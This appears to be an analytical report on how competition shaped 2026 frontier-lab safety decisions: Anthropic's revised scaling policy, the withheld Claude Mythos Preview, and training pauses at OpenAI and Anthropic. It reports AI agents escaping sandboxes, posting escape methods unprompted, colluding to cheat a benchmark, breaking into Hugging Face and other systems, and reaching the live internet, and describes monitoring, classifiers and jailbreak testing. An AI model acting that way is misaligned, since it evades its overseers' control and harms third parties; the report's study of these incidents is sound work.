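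Anthropic mainly argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe. It says that if it stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost quotes a company statement that cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

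The company also gave reasons less related to rivals. Anthropic (2026) wrote that some of the safeguards it had planned for later levels might be impossible for any company acting alone. The think tank RAND describes a top level of security, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic had also found it hard to tell when a model crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high.

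Anthropic tried to settle the question by supporting a long laboratory trial. The results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Fast development can therefore weaken safety evidence even when nobody cuts a test short. If a trial takes nine months and a lab releases a stronger model every three months, the results apply to a model that is three releases old.

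### What the old promise was worth

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken a commitment, and that some concluded that no lab's safety promises were worth anything. The Wall Street Journal said in its headline that Anthropic had dialed back its commitments because of competitive pressure, a description Mowshowitz considers oversimplified but not wrong.

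Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later came to view it more favorably. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because it would no longer hurt its reputation by breaking a public promise. They also think a real pause would have warned governments convincingly, whereas a report that calls the risk too high while defending the launch would attract much less attention. And they argue that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

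On the other side, they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. The old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, since doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a halt. The exception for rivals gave it another reason to play down how much risk its own models added. They thought it was better to drop the promise openly than to keep one that Anthropic wouldn't follow. The new policy also requires a published risk report every three to six months, covering some internal models as well as public ones. These reports still depend mostly on Anthropic's own account, and outside review is mandatory only in narrow circumstances.

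This defense is fairly persuasive about honesty, but the restraint is still gone. Only a short appendix on competitors remains. It focuses on "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay if necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
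| Anthropic has strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed the rivals' overall risk reduction | Yes |
| A rival has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Anthropic has not promised to delay in a close race where one rival is careless, which is the situation it says it fears. It also doesn't have to delay unless it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors. OpenAI's and Anthropic's best public models were level in November 2026, so the promise about a clear lead would have been hard to trigger. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May 2026, and the April 2 version kept the appendix.

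This case is the strongest evidence here that competition changed a safety commitment, because Anthropic gave that reason itself in a formal document. But Anthropic also wrote that the situation it described "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because it expected pressure, before any rival had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind. It didn't remove any existing safeguards, so its commitment about future models weakened but protection did not immediately drop.

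### What broader comparisons can show

A few examples from three companies can't show how much competition matters in general, and the broader comparisons mostly measure other things. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that had published safety frameworks by the time Google released its September 2025 version, whereas only Anthropic had published one by September 2023. But the promises in these documents got weaker in these years even as the number of documents rose.

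In July 2025, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and both xAI and Meta a D. These companies compete in the same market, so the spread suggests that competition leaves each of them a good deal of choice about safety. The companies with the best models generally got better grades, which doesn't fit a simple trade-off between speed and safety. But richer labs can afford more safety staff, and the index relies heavily on what companies publish. The index also can't show whether any of these companies would have tested longer without rivals.

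To find out whether competition shortens safety testing, researchers would need the date on which each lab began testing the final version of each model, across dozens of launches. They could then check whether testing was shorter when a rival had just launched, after allowing for how new the model was and how much of the testing was automated. Labs publish release dates and system cards but rarely the dates testing began, so outsiders can at best infer an upper limit on how long it lasted, as with Claude Opus 4.5. Delays in publishing safety documents are easier to measure, but a company can avoid a delay by deciding that no document is required, as happened with GPT-4.1.

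### Practices that spread between labs

Competition has also spread some good practices. Anthropic hoped that its 2023 policy would start a "race to the top", and it claims partial success, saying that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". Google's took somewhat longer, appearing in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's. Eleven companies followed Anthropic in all, by Williams and Freund's count.

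OpenAI's framework contains better evidence of copying, since OpenAI is a rival with no reason to flatter Anthropic. In a footnote, OpenAI wrote that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's policy. In another, it credited Meta's framework with helping to shape its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. Anthropic says some companies have also introduced filters like its own for biological weapons requests. Amodei admits that Anthropic has borrowed from its rivals too.

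Companies had reasons besides imitation to publish safety frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments they would publish them, and California, New York and the European Union later began to require them. Still, Anthropic's policy came before all of these, so lawmakers had an example to work from.

The practices that spread most easily were easy to adopt or useful to the company that adopted them. Publishing a framework takes little effort, and a good filter protects a lab from scandal. A promise to halt development can do a lab far more harm, yet OpenAI made one too. Under its 2025 framework, if a model reaches "Critical", the most dangerous level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. However, the framework's exception for competition also covers that level. Three labs added such exceptions within months: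 Anthropic broadened its own in October 2024, Google DeepMind linked its safeguards to the rest of the field in February 2025, and OpenAI added its provision that April. The order is consistent with copying, although three companies facing the same problem could easily have reached the same answer separately.

Williams and Freund feared that other labs would use Anthropic's 2026 change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Google's April 2026 update came less than two months later, but it only weakly supports that fear, because Google's 2025 framework already allowed it to adjust its recommended security for a model no more capable than other widely available models.

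In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on steps to address AI safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

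## Claude Mythos Preview, a model announced but withheld from general release

In April 2026, six weeks after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model it had trained, but withheld it from general release. Supporters saw this as a warning about computer security that Anthropic made at its own expense, while sceptics saw it as advertising. The announcement did warn people, and officials in Washington and London reacted within days. But Anthropic probably gave up less than it seems by holding the model back, and OpenAI made a competing offer within a week.

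### From a leak to an announcement

The public first heard of the model by accident. On March 26, Nolan reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (2026) that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files publicly searchable, including a draft announcement of a model called Claude Mythos. Anthropic blamed human error and confirmed that a few customers were testing the model. The draft described a new tier of model, larger and more expensive than Anthropic's Opus models and "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Anthropic planned to give defenders early access so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. Rivals could read the main facts twelve days before the official announcement.

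Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since February 24, the day the company's weaker safety policy took effect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model says that early training results worried the company enough to hold a 24-hour alignment review before wide internal use, which it had never done before. The review missed some serious problems. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to break out of a secured computer and message the researcher in charge. The model succeeded, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. Anthropic admitted that it hadn't known how much risk these early versions posed when it first deployed them. It saw no misbehavior that severe in the final version.

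Anthropic officially announced the model, now called Claude Mythos Preview, on April 7 in *Project Glasswing* (2026), named after a program that gave selected organizations access to it. The launch partners were the cloud companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

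The terms allowed partners to use the model only for cybersecurity work. Anthropic monitored their use for signs of an attack but didn't block suspicious requests, because defenders often have to build an attack to prove that a flaw is real.

Anthropic said it was withholding the model largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had found thousands of serious flaws that developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic was most worried by the model's ability to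 turn flaws into working attacks and combine them into a complete break-in.

Anthropic's safety policy did not require it to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from general release, according to a footnote in the system card.

### What the model could do

Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with its previous best model and with figures its rivals had published:

| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
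|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (difficult software engineering) | 77.8% | 57.7% | 54.2% | 53.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (no tools) | 56.8% | 39.8% | 44.4% | 40.0% |
| USAMO 2026 (olympiad mathematics proofs) | 97.6% | 95.2% | 74.4% | 42.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 94.5% | 92.8% | 94.3% | 91.3% |

The lead was largest in software engineering. In science and olympiad mathematics, at least one rival was nearly level.

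Most of the standard cybersecurity tests had become too easy for Mythos Preview. It solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran from the Cybench benchmark, in all ten attempts at each. In a harder test, the model had to turn crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Mythos Preview did this with four bugs, whereas Opus 4.6 could use only one and did so unreliably. Anthropic ran this test without some of Firefox's defenses, so the result doesn't mean that the model could take over an ordinary user's computer.

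Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, also tested the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time at expert-level tasks that no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. It finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't tell whether such an attack would succeed against a well-protected company.

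Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen such tests into one score. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released later in April, was about three months ahead. Epoch AI found that sceptics who had argued the two models were equally good were often relying on results from an early version of Mythos Preview, or on tests where both models scored near the maximum.

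The evidence that Mythos Preview improves on earlier models is weaker for finding flaws than for exploiting them. AISLE, a security start-up, claims that some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic publicized. In curl, a heavily audited piece of networking software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than the AI tools the project had used before. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview mainly raises fewer false alarms and more accurately identifies which flaws matter.

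### The same class of model goes on sale

In April, Anthropic said it eventually wanted everyone to have models of this class, once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous output. It released Claude Fable 5, a public model of this class with such safeguards, on June 9, nine weeks after the announcement. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out how quickly the company had gone from treating existing safeguards as insufficient to selling a public version.

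Anthropic relied mainly on classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for dangerous requests. When one detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told. The classifiers also screen for distillation, attempts to copy the model by collecting its answers. Anthropic set them to be overcautious to release the model quickly, and expected them to interrupt fewer than 5% of sessions. It also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to help investigate attacks.

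In tests where no one tried to trick them, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making progress on offensive cyber tasks. Outsiders then spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards for almost any request, and didn't find one. But the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test. Project Glasswing's partners got Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted.

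The speed of the release is weaker evidence of exaggeration than it looks, because Anthropic blocked the ability it had been worried about. Customers could use nearly all of Fable 5's abilities for ordinary programming, but anyone who tried to use it to attack a network got Opus 4.8 instead.

On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could comply only by turning off both models for everyone. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials seemed to be reacting to a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same. The government relaxed the controls on June 30, after what Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described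 as two weeks of work with Anthropic on the model's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

### How much withholding cost

Anthropic gave up two months of general sales of its best model, which makes its warning about the model more believable, because a company that only wanted attention would choose a cheaper way to get it. Simon Willison, an independent developer, found the danger credible enough to call the restriction necessary in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary* (2026).

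But Anthropic might not have been able to sell the model widely in April. Its leaked draft described the model as expensive to run and not yet ready for general release. Even in June, Anthropic was short of capacity. Fable 5 cost 60% less than Mythos Preview, yet Anthropic planned to include it in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks because it couldn't be sure of having enough chips. The $100 million in credits, which Anthropic valued at its own prices, equaled about 1% of its 2025 revenue.

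Anthropic also kept most of what a lab gains from having the best model. It gave up having the strongest public model for a while, but it still had the strongest internal one and had announced it publicly. Its researchers kept using Mythos Preview, and those it surveyed put their productivity at roughly four times what it would be without AI. Anthropic estimated that this less than doubled the overall pace of its research.

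The warning may have hurt Anthropic more in June. The company had spent two months telling officials that models of this class were dangerous, so it is not surprising that they acted when they heard of a way around the safeguards. A company that had said less might have kept its product on the market. This is a guess, since Anthropic said the letter it received from the government gave no details of the government's concern.

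### Officials and software makers

American officials moved fastest. On April 7, the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called bank chiefs to the Treasury to make sure they knew about the risk, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). The Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* counts five banks, all large enough to matter to the whole financial system. White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting in Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) but played it down, noting that the bankers were already in town. Wall Street banks soon began testing the model themselves, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos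 With Banks* (2026).

The British response took a little longer:

- On April 14, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said that regulators had to understand the model quickly.
- On April 22, a group of financial institutions convened by the Bank met about Mythos and declared the industry "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026).
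- On May 15, the Bank, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury warned that current frontier models could already outdo a skilled human at cyber work, faster and more cheaply. CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026) adds that Anthropic had agreed, at Bailey's request, to brief the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally.

Bailey wrote in his *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail* that the Bank had also called for countries to coordinate the testing of frontier models before wider release.

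These reactions help show why private warnings from Anthropic would not have been enough. Anthropic did talk to the US government before the announcement, which may be why the Treasury could act on the same day. But in Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026), Bailey gave the impression that he had learned of the model from the news, describing how he woke up one Friday to reports that Anthropic might be able to "crack the whole cyber risk world". A private list of contacts would have missed many people, including the volunteers who maintain much of the world's open-source software.

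The flaws that organizations reported are better evidence than meetings, which don't fix software, or a sector's claim to be prepared two weeks after a warning, which may just be meant to reassure customers. Across 21 large organizations, Epoch AI counted 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 average, and 262% more in May. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first 50 or so partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws by June 2, and that Anthropic was adding about 150 organizations to the program.

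Some of that increase must come from money and attention. A company that gets free access to a good tool, and hears that attackers will soon have one too, will look harder for flaws, and it might have found many of the same ones with an older model. This hardly matters for judging the announcement as a warning, because the announcement was meant to get defenders to look. A more serious limit is that the 10,000 figure counts flaws that partners found, and some of them will have taken much longer to fix.

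Defenders didn't get much of a head start. If Epoch AI's trend had continued, other models would have matched Mythos Preview's cyber skills around November 2026, seven months after the announcement. GPT-5.5 closed part of the gap within weeks.

### Rivals and investors

On April 14, a week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). This version of its existing model refuses fewer security requests and can analyze compiled programs without their source code. Only vetted security firms, organizations and researchers could use it at first. OpenAI also said it was expanding its access program to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. Willison (2026) read the new model as OpenAI's response to Mythos.

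The timing fits that reading, although OpenAI had started the access program in February, before the leak. OpenAI had trained a special version of an existing model, which takes far less time than training a new base model. A company that read about Mythos on March 26 had 19 days to finish such a version, or to bring forward the launch of one it was already preparing. GPT-5.4-Cyber mainly offered wider access for defenders, which by Ding's test doesn't count as an attempt to catch up.

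OpenAI copied little of Anthropic's restraint. It wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", which reads like a criticism of Anthropic's hand-picked list. It expected safeguards like its current ones to be enough to release stronger models broadly, and released GPT-5.5 that month. Anthropic later moved closer to OpenAI's approach. In October it opened three levels of access that security professionals could apply for, and moved its Glasswing partners into one of them.

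Google first responded by joining the program as a launch partner, and its cloud service was one of four places where participants could buy Mythos Preview. Google was using and reselling a competitor's best model while it worked on its own. It didn't get close to the frontier again until it released Gemini 4 Argon in October, so if the announcement sped up Google's work, the effect took a while to show.

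It is harder to tell whether the announcement changed anyone's *training* plans. GPT-5.5 came out too soon for OpenAI to have started it in response. GPT-6 Astra followed in September, so its training could have begun after the leak, but OpenAI was going to build a successor anyway.

Anthropic gave its rivals some useful information. They could learn from the draft that training a larger model had been successful. In the system card, Anthropic added that its models had begun improving at 1.9 to 4.3 times the earlier rate, and that the gains it could identify came from advances by human researchers. It kept the details of those advances secret, but a competitor would still have learned that there was something to look for. A warning about software flaws required none of this information, nor did it require the olympiad mathematics score that Anthropic included. Anthropic publishes such results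 with every model, so including them may have been habit or a commitment to openness, but they also served as publicity.

The leaked files contain a better clue about marketing. They describe a retreat at an English country manor where the heads of large European companies would meet Amodei and try unreleased Claude capabilities. Anthropic said it was one of a series of such events. A company that shows unreleased capabilities to potential customers knows that scarcity helps sales, but this doesn't show that Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview for that reason.

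The Mythos announcement's effect on Anthropic's value is nearly impossible to isolate. The company had no publicly traded shares in April, so there was no daily price from which to measure a reaction. Its $1.2 trillion valuation in November came after months of Fable 5 sales and very fast revenue growth, which could explain the valuation on their own.

OpenAI had faced the same charge of self-promotion over GPT-2. It announced the model in February 2019 but published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The main difference, which Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* points out, is that OpenAI didn't know what GPT-2 might do, whereas Anthropic had found specific flaws that attackers could use. OpenAI also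 ended its restrictions by releasing all of GPT-2, while Anthropic ended its own by putting Fable 5 on sale with its cyber abilities blocked. GPT-2 was also much easier to copy, and two researchers from Brown University published their own version in August 2019, before OpenAI had released the full model. In 2026 only a few companies, all of them Anthropic's rivals, could have built something like Mythos Preview.

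## Training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, July to October 2026

Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April 2026 because attackers might misuse it. Three months later, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test without being told to. That incident and several others led OpenAI and Anthropic to stop parts of their training between July and October. The two labs had almost equally good models, and the simplest models of a race predict that labs this close won't slow down for safety. But the pauses were short, and each company was reacting to its own incidents more than to its rival.

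### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software, running them in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) with their usual safeguards reduced. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents running mainly on an unreleased research model escaped their sandboxes and shared what they learned with one another. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

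The agents were mostly trying to cheat on the test by finding its answers. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and the company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and admitted its role on July 21. It had missed an earlier chance to stop the tests. In late May, one of its teams had noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission, but the managers who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know how serious this behavior was. OpenAI made repairs and restarted the tests.

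### What each company stopped

Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-capable tools in its research systems, then decided case by case what could resume. In late July it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Smaller training runs, other research and its products continued, according to Fortune (2026).

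On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, its next model, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. This concern was separate from the break-in, in which Astra had played no part. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, disclosed the two-week stop and said that the company's largest planned RL run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs.

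OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, which led to Anthropic's pause. On July 30 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computers, after an outside tester's environment had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. On August 4 the UK's AI Security Institute reported another incident. Its staff had recorded 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 test runs, and 17 of the actions involved Claude Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The institute had given the models internet access on purpose and found no real-world harm.

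*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company paused the "higher-risk" RL environments, which are sets of tasks and tools that its unreleased models practise with. Anthropic also stopped outside cybersecurity tests of those models and briefly stopped its own. Press reports made this response sound broader than it was. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, wrote that the company had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks.

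OpenAI's last pause began with an incident on September 20, when an agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web reached a public chatbot on the live internet. OpenAI ended the agent's training run. It then halted all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days.

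| | OpenAI, from late July | OpenAI's largest RL run | Anthropic, around August | OpenAI, after September 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Hugging Face break-in | The break-in and Astra's cyber capability | Incidents in outside tests | An agent reached the live internet |
| What stopped | RL on the latest models meant for release | One very large run | Higher-risk RL environments, cyber tests | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models |
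| What continued | Smaller runs, other research, products | Smaller runs and evaluations | Other RL | Work on less capable models |
| Length | Two weeks | Until August 28, probably about a month | Several weeks, longer for some environments | 11 days |
| Needed to resume | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring | More evidence of safe behavior, a more secure environment | Automatic blocking of escape attempts, manual review of some environments | A confirmed fix and further attacks by testers |
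| Disclosed | August 18, after it ended | August 18, during the hold | August 31, when most RL had resumed | September 25, during the stop |

The new monitoring was the largest change at OpenAI. Before July, the company focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and left some training and evaluations with tools unmonitored. It now requires monitoring for all RL training and evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the alert is among the most serious and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to stop the work.

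Anthropic built a similar system that blocks an attempted escape before it happens. It also asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to check before each test that the sandbox is closed, and to tell the model explicitly what it may not do.

Anthropic had also paused part of its work in April, when it froze all changes to its RL environments for about a month because staff were adding new ones faster than the company could check them. It found problems in over 10% of the environments it was using, such as tasks that a model could pass only by cheating. It disclosed the freeze four months later. This is good evidence that a lab will slow part of its work without a public scandal forcing it to, though Anthropic also had a commercial reason, since broken tasks make training worse.

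### What the rival did during each pause

In August, OpenAI and Anthropic had both stopped some RL training at the same time, though they hadn't agreed to do so. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's announcement with Anthropic's insistence, days earlier, that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. Anthropic later said that its own pause began after the July incidents, lasted several weeks and was mostly over by August 31, so the pause was probably in force when the company said this. News readers in mid-August would have concluded that only OpenAI had slowed down.

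The pauses were close together because the incidents were. OpenAI's disclosure revealed a dangerous failure that Anthropic might share, which led Anthropic to look for it in its own tests and do more safety work. In Ding's model, by contrast, a safety warning can make a rival speed up.

Neither lab delayed its next launch for long. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1, the day after it disclosed its pause, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. On the same day, OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, and the model was on sale by September 11. Both companies had probably done most of the training for these models before their pauses, so the launches don't show that either company sped up to exploit the other's pause.

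OpenAI's 11-day stop in September gave rivals a clearer chance to gain ground, because OpenAI announced it while it was in force. Anthropic announced no matching pause. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace cannot show whether Anthropic slowed down, because the estimate covers a year of progress and a change lasting 11 days would barely affect it. Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October, but it must have started training the model well before September 20. Rivals could not plan and complete a large training run in 11 days, so the stop is weak evidence of what would happen if one lab stopped for six months.

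The timing of the disclosures made it even harder for a rival to respond. OpenAI's two-week stop was over before the company described it, and Anthropic's was nearly over when that company disclosed it. In September, OpenAI disclosed the incident within five days, but according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), it didn't announce until October 23 that training had resumed about three weeks earlier. A competitor that had decided to pause for as long as OpenAI did would have stayed paused for those three weeks after OpenAI had restarted. If labs want rivals to match their restraint, they have to report the end of a pause as promptly as the start.

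### What the pauses cost

OpenAI has said several times that the pauses were expensive but has not given a total. In August it wrote that securing its research systems had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Altman said in September that the shift towards safety would have a cost but was worth it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, that it had paused "at a real competitive cost".

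OpenAI's two stops lasted 14 and 11 days. At the frontier's usual pace of 16.6 ECI points a year, a company that made no progress for 25 days would fall behind by about 1.1 points, or 2.3 if the field were moving twice as fast. These figures are rough upper limits. OpenAI lost less because much of its work continued and some of its chips could run experiments instead. The estimate excludes the largest RL run, which OpenAI held back for longer.

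The September stop probably cost OpenAI more per day than the July one because it covered more. Micah Carroll, who works on the company's preparations for self-improving AI, wrote that "all inference" for its most capable models had stopped (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). That would have kept OpenAI's researchers from using those models to help with their own work.

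The monitoring may set OpenAI back more than either pause. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. With a fixed number of chips, the company could do 1/1.2, or about 83%, as much of that work. OpenAI's computing power has been quadrupling each year, and at that rate it takes about seven weeks to grow by 20%. For as long as the monitoring continues, OpenAI can therefore do about as much of the monitored work as it could have done without monitoring seven weeks earlier.

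The public results show little damage. OpenAI still took first place on the ECI with Astra in September and was level with Anthropic in November. According to *“Slamming on the brakes”* (Liu, 2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Altman had said that the August slowdown would affect later releases more than the next one. Some of the damage may therefore not be visible yet.

OpenAI took these risks when investors were already disappointed and both it and Anthropic were preparing to go public. Liu relays reports that OpenAI's revenue grew 18% between the first and second quarters of 2026, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic had reported more than $11.5 billion in revenue for the second quarter.

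### Pauses for safety and delays for other reasons

Labs also delay models that aren't good enough or that they don't have the chips to train. In May 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed Llama 4 Behemoth, its largest model, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. Elon Musk moved xAI's Grok 5 from the end of 2025 to early 2026 while xAI was still building Colossus 2, the data center meant for it. In April 2026 the company's leading model was still Grok 4.3 Beta. Google had also fallen behind by the summer of 2026. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, attributes this partly to internal politics and a lack of focus, but this is an outsider's guess.

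These companies wanted to go faster and couldn't, so their delays aren't evidence of whether they would willingly give up a lead, even if the extra months gave them more time for testing. A company in that position would also look better if it said it was being careful, and some readers Liu quotes suspected that "paused for safety" would become a standard excuse for training runs that had gone badly. Siegler lists other explanations that cynics gave in August: the labs wanted to shut out competitors, save money before going public, or cope with a shortage of chips.

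The evidence doesn't fit very well with the idea that OpenAI used its summer pauses as an excuse to hide a failed model. Hugging Face had reported the break-in before OpenAI admitted responsibility, and METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, investigated it independently. Astra's scores also suggest that OpenAI wasn't hiding a failed model. Altman had admitted to trouble in pretraining, but the company had stopped reinforcement learning (RL).

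A chip shortage is more plausible as a partial motive. In September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because so many people were using Astra, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Pausing research would have freed some chips for customers later that month. But the shortage Siddiqui describes came after Astra's launch, so it can't explain why OpenAI stopped training in July.

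The pauses were also a way to avoid visible failures. Hacking another company can lead to lawsuits and new laws, so even a selfish lab would want to prevent a repeat. Critics of the race models expected labs to protect themselves against this sort of harm. The pauses don't show that a lab would stop as readily for a danger that outsiders hadn't noticed.

### Criticism of the pauses and the companies' answers

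Critics mainly objected that each company decided for itself when it was safe to continue. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also thought serious preventive controls were still missing. Liu reports similar doubts among readers, who asked what evidence outsiders could see that OpenAI had met its own conditions.

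The September incident supports these critics. It came 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest RL run under new security rules, and Kahn concluded that the August improvements had not been enough. OpenAI admitted that its case for safety had depended on the assumption that the model couldn't reach the live internet. An outside reviewer would have had less reason to want the run to start, though they might have missed the same gap.

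Other critics wanted the labs to stop. In a letter reproduced in *The Pacing of the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Senator Bernie Sanders quoted earlier promises to pause back to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and demanded that they keep them. OpenAI had promised to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it had adequate safeguards. On August 7 it said only that it couldn't rule out that Astra was at that level. It confirmed on September 1 that Astra was, in the same post where it declared the safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development for weeks, but it chose which parts and never formally declared a halt under that promise.

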